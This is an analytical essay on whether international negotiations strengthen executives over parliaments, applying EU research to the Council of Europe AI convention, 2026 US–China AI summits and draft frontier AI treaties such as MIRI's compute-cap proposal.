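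The objection is convincing for the Europe of the 1990s, the period Phelan mostly describes, but it fits the Treaty of Rome badly. The French Fourth Republic had a weak executive, which is why Mollet had to work around his own ministries. Phelan does not examine Moravcsik's four cases at length and concentrates on his shorter examples. Both may be right about different periods, since negotiating abroad could have strengthened a weak French government in the 1950s but added little by the 1990s, when a new constitution had already given French governments control over much of parliament's work. Phelan also notes that Moravcsik himself later judged the effect of monetary cooperation on domestic power to be "relatively modest".

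*The anatomy of autonomy* (Fioretos 1997), an earlier reply to Moravcsik, focused on the independence that governments lose as their economies become more interdependent. That is a separate question, because a government can become more constrained by markets while gaining power over its parliament.

To separate the effect of international cooperation from a general decline of parliament, researchers would need to follow one parliament before and after a policy moved to the international level, and compare that policy with one that remained domestic. Suppose the share of the government's trade proposals that parliament changes falls from 30 to 5 per cent after trade policy moves, while the share of health proposals it changes falls from 30 to 25 per cent over the same years. General decline would then account for about 5 points of the 25-point fall in trade, and the move for about 20. If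 the health share had also fallen to 5 per cent, the move would account for none of the fall in trade.

Researchers could also compare countries. If Phelan is right, governments that already dominated parliament should have found it easier to join and comply, and strong domestic institutions should have kept most of their influence afterwards. If Moravcsik is right, the parliaments that were strongest before joining should have lost the most. Neither makes this comparison; both argue from selected examples.

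### When ministers speak for their coalition

There is better statistical evidence on cabinets. In a coalition, a minister who negotiates abroad may pursue one party's policy or a compromise between all the parties that keep the government in office. Franchino and Wratil's *Representing the Compromise* examines 1,694 positions that governments from 22 countries took in the EU Council between 1996 and 2008 on 145 economic issues, such as how many emission permits to give airlines. Experts in Brussels had placed each government on a scale from 0 (the most left-wing position) to 100 (the most right-wing). Franchino and Wratil then used election manifestos to estimate where a compromise between the governing parties would lie, giving larger parties more weight. For minority governments, they included the opposition parties whose support the government needed.

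In this model, a coalition partner challenges a minister only if the gain is worth the effort. Suppose the minister's party wants 0, its partner wants 10, and each party's loss is the square of its distance from the result. If the partner accepts 0, it loses 100. If it forces a compromise at 5, it loses 25 plus the effort of preparing and arguing for an alternative, measured on the same scale. It will therefore challenge the minister if that effort is below 75. A minister who expects a challenge will move just far enough to prevent it. If the effort is 24, the minister can offer 3, because the partner then loses 49 whether it accepts or fights. In general, the minister can ignore a partner at distance *x* if the effort of a challenge is more than 3*x*²/4, so parties that are further apart are more likely to fight.

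Parliamentary oversight and coordination between ministries can both make a challenge easier. Oversight gives parties outside the cabinet information and sometimes a say in the decision. Ministries coordinate through regular committees on EU business and a central office that settles disputes. Franchino and Wratil estimated how far a government's position in Brussels moved when the compromise at home moved by one point.

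| Situation at home | Movement in the government's position |
|---|---|
| Majority government, little coordination | 0.01 |
| Majority government, strong coordination | 0.55 |
| Minority government, strong coordination but little oversight | 0.01 |
| Minority government, strong coordination and strong oversight | 0.65 |

If a left-wing coalition replaced a right-wing one 40 points away, a well-coordinated majority government's position in Brussels would move 22 points, and a poorly coordinated one's would move less than half a point. Half of the 22 countries had strong coordination, including Denmark, France and Poland. The other half, including Germany and Italy, had little or none, and the coalition's compromise had almost no measurable influence on what their ministers said in Brussels. Ministers also followed the compromise more closely when the coalition was ideologically divided, as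 the model predicts.

Parliamentary oversight brought ministers closer to the compromise only under minority governments. The political scientists Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg had earlier found that coalition parties keep one another in check on domestic policy mainly through parliament. Governing parties may therefore settle European disputes inside the executive that they would have settled in parliament at home, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies measured different things.

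A cabinet can keep control of ministers who negotiate abroad by coordinating the ministries, but this disadvantages parliament and perhaps the cabinet too. The coordinating office is often the prime minister's, so stopping a minister from acting alone can strengthen the head of government. Franchino and Wratil see the exclusion of people outside the executive as the main democratic problem. They consider ministers who ignore their coalition a lesser problem because coordination can restrain them. Their measure of ideology is broad, and they could not identify which minister handled each proposal. They also did not compare European with domestic policy directly, so their results show when ministers act alone but not whether the EU made them more likely to.

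### The euro crisis

The strongest recent evidence for executive dominance comes from the euro crisis, which began soon after these data end. From 2009, several countries that used the euro, beginning with Greece, struggled to borrow at affordable rates. EU law left budgets largely to national governments, so the heads of government took charge. Fabbrini's *Between Crises and Decision-Making* describes how leaders monopolised the main decisions at summits, with support from their finance ministers. Governments also wrote treaties outside EU law, including one creating a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism. The European Parliament had no part in the decisions, and the creditor countries, above all Germany, had the most influence on the terms.

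During the eurozone crisis, national parliaments still had to vote on rescue measures, often with little time and under threat of financial collapse if they refused. In October 2011 Slovakia's parliament was the only one in the eurozone to reject an enlargement of the temporary rescue fund. The government fell, and parliament approved the same measure two days later. In July 2015 eurozone leaders gave Greece three days to pass a first package of tax and pension changes before talks on a new loan could begin. Both parliaments had the legal power to refuse but little practical freedom to do so. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas warned at the time that leaders were building a "post-democratic" system, in which they would agree on policies among themselves and press weakened parliaments to adopt them.

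Fabbrini calls the result an "accountability vacuum". Each leader answers to a national parliament or electorate, but no parliament can hold the European Council as a whole to account. The Commission, by contrast, answers to the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers. In *The Implications of a Dual Executive for Parliamentary Control*, Fabbrini shows that this gap depends on the policy area. The European Parliament has real powers over single market rules, but on matters close to the core of state power it only learns the outcome.

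But the crisis weakened some parliaments more than others. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2012 that the government had told the Bundestag too little about the planned rescue fund, and too late. The court's rulings in these years also required parliamentary approval before Germany could agree to large rescues. A creditor's parliament could thus influence the terms that a debtor's parliament had to accept. The Greek parliament was weak because Greece needed money as well as because of the summits, and it would have been severely weakened even if Greece had negotiated with a single foreign lender.

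The effect of cooperation is also hard to separate from that of the emergency, because urgent decisions usually fall to executives even within one country. Fabbrini finds that leaders were again at the centre of decision-making during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. During the pandemic they agreed to joint borrowing, which the Commission managed, but national governments spent the money and the European Parliament had no decision-making role. However, all these crises arose in fields where the treaties already favoured national governments, so they provide little evidence about fields where parliaments started with more power. Decisions were still difficult without parliament because the leaders needed unanimity, and in December 2023 Hungary vetoed a four-year aid package for Ukraine.

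### Have parliaments recovered?

National parliaments tried to make up for their losses. Every parliament in the EU has set up a committee on European affairs, and many gained rights to see documents and to question ministers before Council meetings. Raunio and the political scientist Simon Hix argued in 2000 that backbenchers had pushed for such reforms largely because they wanted to know as much as ministers did. The political scientist Thomas Winzen scored these powers on criteria such as access to documents, specialised committees and the right to give ministers binding instructions. In Franchino and Wratil's sample, the scores range from 0.28 in Cyprus and 1990s Ireland to 1.75 in Finland and Lithuania.

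These scores measure legal powers, which members of a governing party may not want to use against their own ministers. Franchino and Wratil found no general effect of oversight under majority governments. Under minority governments with strong coordination, the coalition's compromise had a statistically reliable influence only where the score exceeded 1.24, as in Denmark, Latvia, Lithuania and the Czech Republic. Parliaments have therefore recovered some influence in some countries, but this depends on whether the government needs votes from parties outside the cabinet.

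Constitutions have long been moving towards requiring parliamentary approval of treaties, which also counts against any claim that governments everywhere have been escaping parliament. Most executives cannot easily avoid these requirements. *International Law in National Legal Systems* found that countries requiring approval for certain categories of treaty almost always forbid executive agreements on the same subjects, so the wide choice US presidents have between treaties and executive agreements is unusual.

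The trend does not refute Moravcsik, though. If a government moves a subject from an ordinary statute into a treaty, parliament may gain a vote on the treaty but lose the chance to amend the policy. Approval votes would then become more common even as parliament lost influence. The figures also include weak requirements. Cope and colleagues classify Britain since 2010 as having a binding approval requirement, but they call it borderline because parliament need not vote. Most countries also inherited their rules and rarely changed them, so few of these rules can be parliaments' direct response to losing power through international cooperation.

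An approval requirement can still change what a government does. *Domestic Legal Institutions and International Law* examines the Dutch ratification of the UN convention on discrimination against women. In parliament, conservative Christian groups contested the expansion of women's rights, and the need for approval delayed ratification. The requirement also led the country to comply earlier, by changing its policies before it ratified. Someone who looked only at the period after ratification would have concluded that the treaty had no effect.

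### Evidence from newer democracies

Research on countries outside western Europe has focused on newer democracies, where parliaments and parties are often weak. Meyerrose, in *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, argues that international organisations deal mainly with executives and pay more attention to elections than to parliaments, courts or parties. This gives executives resources and standing that their domestic rivals do not get. In later work, Meyerrose adds that when governments hand policy to international organisations, parties and parliaments have less to decide and lose the ability to represent voters or restrain the executive.

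Meyerrose (2023), in *Building strong executives and weak institutions*, applies this argument to the EU's newer members, including Hungary and Poland. To join, these countries had to adopt a large body of European law, which gave executives more work and left parliaments less room to develop their own policies. Zhelyazkova and Egger, in *Does European integration facilitate executive aggrandizement?*, also argue that the Commission's technical way of judging democracy in candidate countries has unintentionally helped executives.

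Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) extend the argument beyond the EU, using data on 97 democracies from 1992 to 2021. They argue that international integration gives aspiring autocrats material support and political cover, because foreign governments expect membership to strengthen democracy eventually and hesitate to punish abuses that seem minor.

Phelan's objection applies here too. A leader who already faces a weak parliament may find it easier to join international organisations, and the same weakness makes it easier to dismantle democracy later. These studies also concern leaders who attack courts, parties and elections, which is much more serious than a government gaining an advantage over parliament in treaty policy. They give reason to expect larger effects where domestic institutions are young, but little evidence that a single treaty would have such effects.

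European findings carry over best to organisations that keep making rules after governments have joined. Moravcsik thought that parliaments had even less power over everyday European legislation than over new treaties, partly because national courts must set aside statutes that conflict with European law. Few other organisations produce as much binding law as the EU or bring leaders together as often. A treaty with fixed terms and no rule-making body would give governments the advantages of negotiation only once, after which parliament could return to its ordinary work.

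How much power shifts to the executive depends as much on the domestic constitution as on the treaty. Most of the European evidence comes from parliamentary systems, where the government normally leads a parliamentary majority and controls the legislative timetable. Phelan expects cooperation to shift power more where the executive is elected separately and does not control the legislature's agenda. The United States has such a system, and its participation would be essential to most frontier AI treaties. A take-it-or-leave-it vote limits Congress, which writes its own bills, far more than it limits a European parliament that seldom rewrites the government's.

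## Who decided the AI agreements made so far?

Governments have not yet concluded a frontier AI treaty, so the closest evidence comes from two sets of talks about AI in general. One produced the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, the first binding AI treaty. The other, a series of meetings between the American and Chinese presidents in 2026, has not produced a treaty.

### How governments drafted the Framework Convention

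The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, made AI a priority in 2019 and appointed a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs what followed, largely from interviews, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The early stage was fairly open. The committee published a feasibility study in December 2020 and held a consultation with more than 200 participants in 2021. A binding treaty had broad support, but participants disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be.

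In 2022 the Committee of Ministers assigned a new committee to negotiate the treaty. All 46 member governments had a vote there, but the European Commission and the United States set much of the agenda and shaped the main provisions. The United States is only an observer at the Council of Europe and had no vote. The Commission spoke for all the EU countries, and its officials deliberately slowed the talks until the EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. The officials wanted to avoid conflict with the EU's own AI Act, which was still unfinished. Negotiations therefore began in earnest only in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024.

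The negotiations lasted a year, which left people outside government little time to contribute. The 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the committee's plenary sessions, but they could not join the drafting group that wrote the text. The group's papers were secret, so NGOs could not ask their members to comment on them. The committee did send drafts to the representatives, but with too little time for a considered reply. NGOs often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure that governments had noticed them.

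The Council of Europe also published two drafts, in February and July 2023, so national parliamentarians could have read the text more than a year before governments signed it. Hoxtell's account contains no evidence that parliaments made much use of this opportunity. Its main actors are the Commission, the United States, civil society and the private sector.

Governments said they needed to draft alone to finish quickly and speak frankly, because leaks of national positions had complicated the talks. Hamilton gave much the same reasons, but they are weaker here than they would be for an arms control treaty, since the convention excludes national security and mostly applies human rights obligations that its parties had already accepted. Hoxtell adds that the committee's own terms of reference called for meaningful participation by civil society. Still, dozens of governments will find it harder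 to compromise if every concession is reported the next day.

The NGOs won some changes. They had pressed for the requirement in Article 16 that governments assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They also obtained a passage on environmental impact in the explanatory report, which courts may use to interpret the treaty, and wording under which national security work is expected to respect international law. Officials told Hoxtell that NGOs had influenced governments' positions. Officials have an obvious reason to say so, but the duty in Article 16 is real. The NGOs failed to get the larger changes they wanted, which were an outright ban on unacceptable uses of AI, clear obligations for early research, and full coverage of companies and national security.

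Companies had the same restricted access and hardly used it. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part, but business representatives realised early on that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them, and far fewer came to the plenaries after the July 2023 draft. Access is a poor measure of influence, because companies had little need to lobby the drafting group when most governments already wanted a flexible treaty built on general principles.

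### How limits on the US president shaped the treaty

One of the most contentious questions in the talks was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a government opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and companies working on their behalf, with each government free to opt in to covering other companies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position.

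This position followed from what the US president could do without Congress, which was still debating whether and how to regulate AI. President Biden could instruct federal agencies, and his executive order on AI applied largely to them. Existing statutes also gave the administration some authority over companies acting for those agencies, but little over what other companies did with AI. US negotiators therefore said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on public-sector use. They presented the opt-in as the only way the United States could sign.

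Under Article 3, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private actors, a government must address the risks, but it can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice, a requirement the Commission won, which stops governments from ignoring the question. The arrangement also spared the United States the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

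In Putnam's terms, the United States had a small win-set and the other governments moved to meet it, much as Schelling would have expected. But the constraint came from the absence of a law, not from a deliberate choice by Congress, which had set no negotiating position. An administration willing to ask Congress for new powers could have accepted more, because a treaty can call for domestic legislation. The American argument was therefore partly about what the president could legally do and partly about what Congress was likely to pass, and foreign governments could not reliably tell the two apart.

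This episode fits Moravcsik's theory badly, because US officials did not use the treaty to get around Congress. According to Hoxtell, they wanted to avoid getting ahead of domestic policymaking, so they declined to commit the country to rules that Congress had not adopted. Congress remained free to decide, but its inaction left people in other countries with a weaker treaty. The other governments gave up automatic coverage of companies in return for a US signature, yet the United States may never ratify the treaty. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who has also rescinded Biden's executive order.

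On national security, it was US officials who wanted the treaty to apply, partly because governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security uses of AI. The Commission had to refuse because the EU governments had given it no mandate to negotiate on security. In the debate over the AI Act, those governments were insisting that security was a matter for each country alone. The final text excludes national security. The two strongest negotiators each removed the subject on which they lacked authority to make commitments, and the treaty's automatic obligations cover little beyond public administration outside the security services.

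### What was left for parliaments

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, gave its opinion on the draft in April 2024, after the negotiators had finished. The Assembly can advise the Committee of Ministers but cannot overrule it. It regretted that the draft was more lenient towards private companies than towards public bodies, and proposed amendments. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 with the opt-in for companies and the exclusion of national security intact.

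The European Parliament had a veto but could not change the text either. It gave its consent on 11 March 2026, two years after the talks ended, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. Its resolution, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states the consent in one line and attaches no conditions.

The Parliament lost less influence through this take-it-or-leave-it vote than it seems. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The Parliament had negotiated the AI Act as an ordinary law, with the power to amend it, so the convention bound the EU to rules that the Parliament had already helped to write. If the Commission had negotiated the treaty before the EU legislated, the Parliament's consent to the treaty would have settled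 much of the later law in advance.

National parliaments in the EU lost more, because they have no ratification to approve. The Council concluded that the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that only the EU has the power to join it, and that the member states should not. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the convention and consider changes to it. If the other parties refuse, the Commission is supposed to propose that member states join as well, and their parliaments could then vote on ratification.

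The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced from a ministerial session in Chișinău. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count toward the required three. Fifteen member states had signed on their own behalf, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none had ratified.

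So far three parties have declared how they will treat private companies. The EU and Norway will apply the convention's obligations to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. Norway's government made its declaration on the day it signed. A parliament asked to approve the convention would do well to read the declaration first, because the declaration matters more for companies than anything in the treaty's text.

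### Summits between Washington and Beijing

The US–China talks have proceeded through a series of leaders' meetings. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Semafor reported that, after the first meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two countries would discuss how to keep advanced AI models away from non-state actors. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed the news and said they looked forward to a briefing on the full scope of the talks.

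American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade consultations just before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump did not seem to want much from the discussions. In a post quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same.

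The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on a Friday. The two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to use it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. But the fact sheet left out details that a warning system needs to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have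 to tell the other.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. The fact sheet promised that "the next exchange" would take place by November, which implies that the officials' talks in September counted as the first. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that work had begun "at President Trump's direction", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also said that the two countries would share methods for testing AI models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

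The same summits also created a Board of Trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had announced the board's first meeting, held by video on 13 November. Neither government appears to have made a similar announcement about the AI dialogue, or to have published its membership, an agenda or any minutes. The officials may well have met, but a member of Congress would have to ask the administration to find out.

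### What members of Congress asked for

Two groups of Democrats wrote to the administration before the September summit. The first letter, dated 18 September, was from 29 members of the House of Representatives to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Its requests included shared "red lines" for AI safety and a standing channel for emergencies, according to the press release (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

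A week later the summit produced an incident channel. The letter to the two secretaries probably did not cause this, because Bessent was already working on the channel that weekend, only a day or two after the letter, when he met Chinese officials to prepare for the summit. But the letter does show that some of the opposition supported the president on this part of the agreement, so he was not using the summit to get around Congress.

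Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, sent the second letter on 23 September, the day before the summit was due to open. They asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models, with technical means of verifying it, and to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* reports that they compared the task with US-Soviet nuclear arms talks. None of these requests appeared in the White House's account of the summit.

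The senators do not seem to have asked for a congressional role in the negotiations. In the passages printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they call for discussions "at the highest level" but not for a briefing, a consultation or a vote. IANS's fuller summary mentions Congress only as a body that should keep working on domestic safeguards in the meantime. The senators also wanted Trump to raise AI personally with Xi instead of leaving it to lower-level talks. His doing so would put the negotiations further under the president's control.

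The letter looks like members willingly leaving foreign policy to the executive, as Raunio describes. But a formal agreement might have needed Senate approval, depending on its legal form, so the senators who asked for one may have assumed they would get a vote. They were also in the minority and could not have forced the administration to consult them. Still, they could easily have asked it to, and their colleagues on the Foreign Relations Committee had expected a briefing in May.

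### An agreement announced on television

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks mentions such an agreement.

Bessent described the agreement in two very different ways during the same interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that selects its own target during a battle is making a military decision, but no one would call the strike a major operation.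 The first version would forbid such a weapon, or at least require a person to supervise it, while the second might allow thousands of them once a general had ordered the attack.

Without a written text, Congress can only ask Bessent what he meant, not which version the president agreed to. China's account does not settle the matter. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a general phrase that does not mention weapons. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and the White House had not yet published its own version when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump and Xi have not given a common account that anyone could challenge, unlike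 the leaders in Moravcsik's executive cartels.

Unwritten agreements are useful because two presidents can reach one quickly, without first persuading their armed forces or legislatures, and it may lead to a firmer one. But it is hard to hold a government accountable for an unwritten agreement in Bovens's sense. Bessent explained himself in a television interview, but the interviewer could not demand documents or impose any consequence. Whether US law requires the administration to report the understanding to Congress is a separate question.

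The Treasury secretary was also an odd choice to announce a commitment about how the armed forces may use AI, because the Treasury is not responsible for weapons. The choice suits a president who settles such matters personally. At the start of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

### Paris and the United Nations

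Two other initiatives followed in November 2026. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

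Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, whereas at the Council of Europe they had sat with the observers. Their signatures are useful because the companies run the tests that the Call describes. But the arrangement makes it harder for a parliament to trace responsibility. If the tests turn out to be poor, a minister can point out that the company made its own promise, and the company does not answer to any parliament for a voluntary commitment.

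On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This would bring in countries that had no seat in Washington, Shenzhen or Paris. It is only a proposal, and Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen a few days earlier that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The deadline is also demanding. The Council of Europe, working with mostly like-minded governments, took almost five years to finish a text after deciding to prioritise AI.

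### Comparing the agreements

| | Framework Convention | September 2026 summit | November 2026 military understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | Mainly the European Commission and the US government | The two presidents and their officials | The two presidents |
| Who saw drafts | Governments throughout, observers with little time to comment, the public twice in 2023 | No published draft | No published draft |
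| Who voted | The European Parliament for the EU; elsewhere it depends on the constitution | No parliament | No parliament |
| What text exists | A treaty and an explanatory report | A White House fact sheet and a separate Chinese account | None, only a minister's description |

The comparison is a little unfair to the US–China talks, which are younger. The Council of Europe had no treaty text at the same stage either, but after just over a year of work it had published a feasibility study that anyone could criticise, and it then consulted outsiders before negotiations began. The American and Chinese governments have published nothing similar about their dialogue. Their rivalry explains part of the difference, since neither wants to reveal what it knows about the other's AI systems, but it does not explain why they could not publish a sentence on human control of weapons that a minister was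 free to read out on television.

Neither case has yet taken much power away from a legislature. The European Parliament wrote the AI Act before it voted on the convention, and Congress could still pass a law on military AI that is stricter or looser than anything Trump and Xi discussed. But Congress cannot tell how much China promised or whether Trump offered something in return, so it would have to write that law without knowing whether China had accepted the same limits.

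## Would a binding treaty on frontier AI concentrate decisions further?

Researchers have drafted several frontier AI treaties, though none is close to adoption. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw more room for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. The drafts set out who would decide what, so they can already be assessed for who would gain power.

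### Three designs

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Its main limit is on training, the long calculation that produces an AI model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, and anyone planning to use more than 10²² would need approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower figure in a week and the upper one in two years. Owners would have to keep any larger group of chips in a facility open to inspectors. The draft would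 also ban research that makes training much more efficient or general-purpose AI much more capable.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every training run above the lower limit. A French company would therefore need permission from an American and a Chinese official for such a run, and France would have no vote on the Council.

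*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which companies could keep building larger models unless the risk became unacceptable. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and several other countries, would choose a computing threshold, audit every model above it, and decide whether the company had to pause. Each government would enforce the decision in its own territory.

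A framework convention starts with general duties and leaves the details to later treaties called protocols, as the UN climate convention of 1992 did. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a hybrid for AI, with firm bans where states already agree and a list of protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. They have in mind a new worldwide treaty with fewer exceptions than the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI.

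| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Villalobos and Maas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²², and a ban on some research | Audits above a threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | General duties, with firm bans where states agree |
| Governing body | A council of the United States and China | A network of national safety institutes | A conference of all the members |
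| Demands on national law | Penalties for banned research, access for inspectors, protection for whistleblowers | Reporting rules for cloud companies and a power to stop development | Statutes to carry out the general duties, then more for each protocol |

A framework convention would give parliaments more occasions to vote, because each protocol is a treaty in its own right. But the first vote would be on duties too vague to mean much, and the later ones might come too late. Long delays are common but not inevitable. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it, while the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only four months after its parent convention.

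### Who would know enough to object?

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would join later. It starts with two countries because a treaty is easier to adjust when few governments have to consent. But the number of negotiators also affects what a parliament can find out. In the numerical example, parliament could not tell that foreign governments would have settled for 40. Somebody usually leaks such information when 46 governments negotiate, as at the Council of Europe. In a negotiation between two rivals, the only outsiders who know what was on offer are the rival's officials, and Congress cannot realistically call them as witnesses.

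A two-member council is not technically necessary. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. It set an even lower threshold, 10²¹ operations, which all members would have met in Geneva to review at least once a year.

Verification would produce a lot of secret information. Under the MIRI draft, members would submit a register of their large chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Companies seeking approval for a training run would show inspectors their code and data. The technical staff would pass everything they learned to the United States and China. To protect this information, Scher and colleagues suggest adopting the "third party rule" used by intelligence agencies, which forbids passing on shared information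 without the consent of the agency that supplied it. They note that the rule can exclude even oversight bodies. A parliamentary committee might then hear that China was complying without seeing the evidence.

Much of this secrecy looks unnecessary. According to the draft's own commentary, the largest data centres are hard to hide and many are already public knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, protects confidential data and still publishes detailed reports. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical staff publish detailed test results only if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Negotiators could instead require publication unless the results would expose an intelligence source, a military site or a company's code.

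Technical judgements are harder to open to parliamentary scrutiny. The drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Their own treaty leaves the institutes to set the figure, so a parliament voting on it would not know whether it was regulating small laboratories or only the largest companies. A finding that a model was too dangerous would be even harder for parliament to check. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings, and governments would probably limit that access to staff with security clearance.

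Presidents and prime ministers do not have this expertise either. Most of it is in the companies, which have an interest in reassuring results. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. A treaty based on audits would therefore give power to agencies and their technical advisers, and would strengthen the head of government only if the agencies answered to the leader's office.

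Speed is another reason to leave parliaments out. Under the MIRI draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and five days to answer a complaint. At that pace, parliaments can only review decisions after they are made.

Speed is a much weaker argument for hurrying the vote on the treaty itself, though leaders might use it that way too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If parliaments took two years to approve a limit of 10²⁴, the delay would seriously weaken it, because companies could then build models at the limit that would have needed nine times as much computing when governments signed. But on the same estimate, a month of debate would loosen the limit by only about 10 per cent, and negotiators could allow for that by setting it slightly lower at the start.

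### When failure is frightening

Fear of having no treaty at all could weaken parliaments more than any of this. In the earlier example, parliament's ideal was 30 on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 100. It accepted anything up to 60, which was as far from its ideal as no deal. Now suppose members come to believe that an unregulated race could end in disaster, and so consider no deal as bad as a rule 70 points from their ideal. Parliament would then accept anything up to 100.

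| Who settles the terms, subject to a vote in parliament | Result if no deal is 0 | Result if no deal is −40 |
|---|---|---|
| A leader who wants 55 | 55 | 55 |
| A leader who wants 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Foreign governments that want 80 | 60 | 80 |

Fear makes no difference to a leader who wants 55, since parliament would have accepted that anyway. But a leader who wants 80 now gets it, when parliament would previously have accepted no more than 60. In the last row, the more moderate leader also does worse, because they can no longer use parliament's veto to stop foreign governments from pushing past 60. Foreign governments may also be frightened, in which case the government that fears failure least can hold out for better terms.

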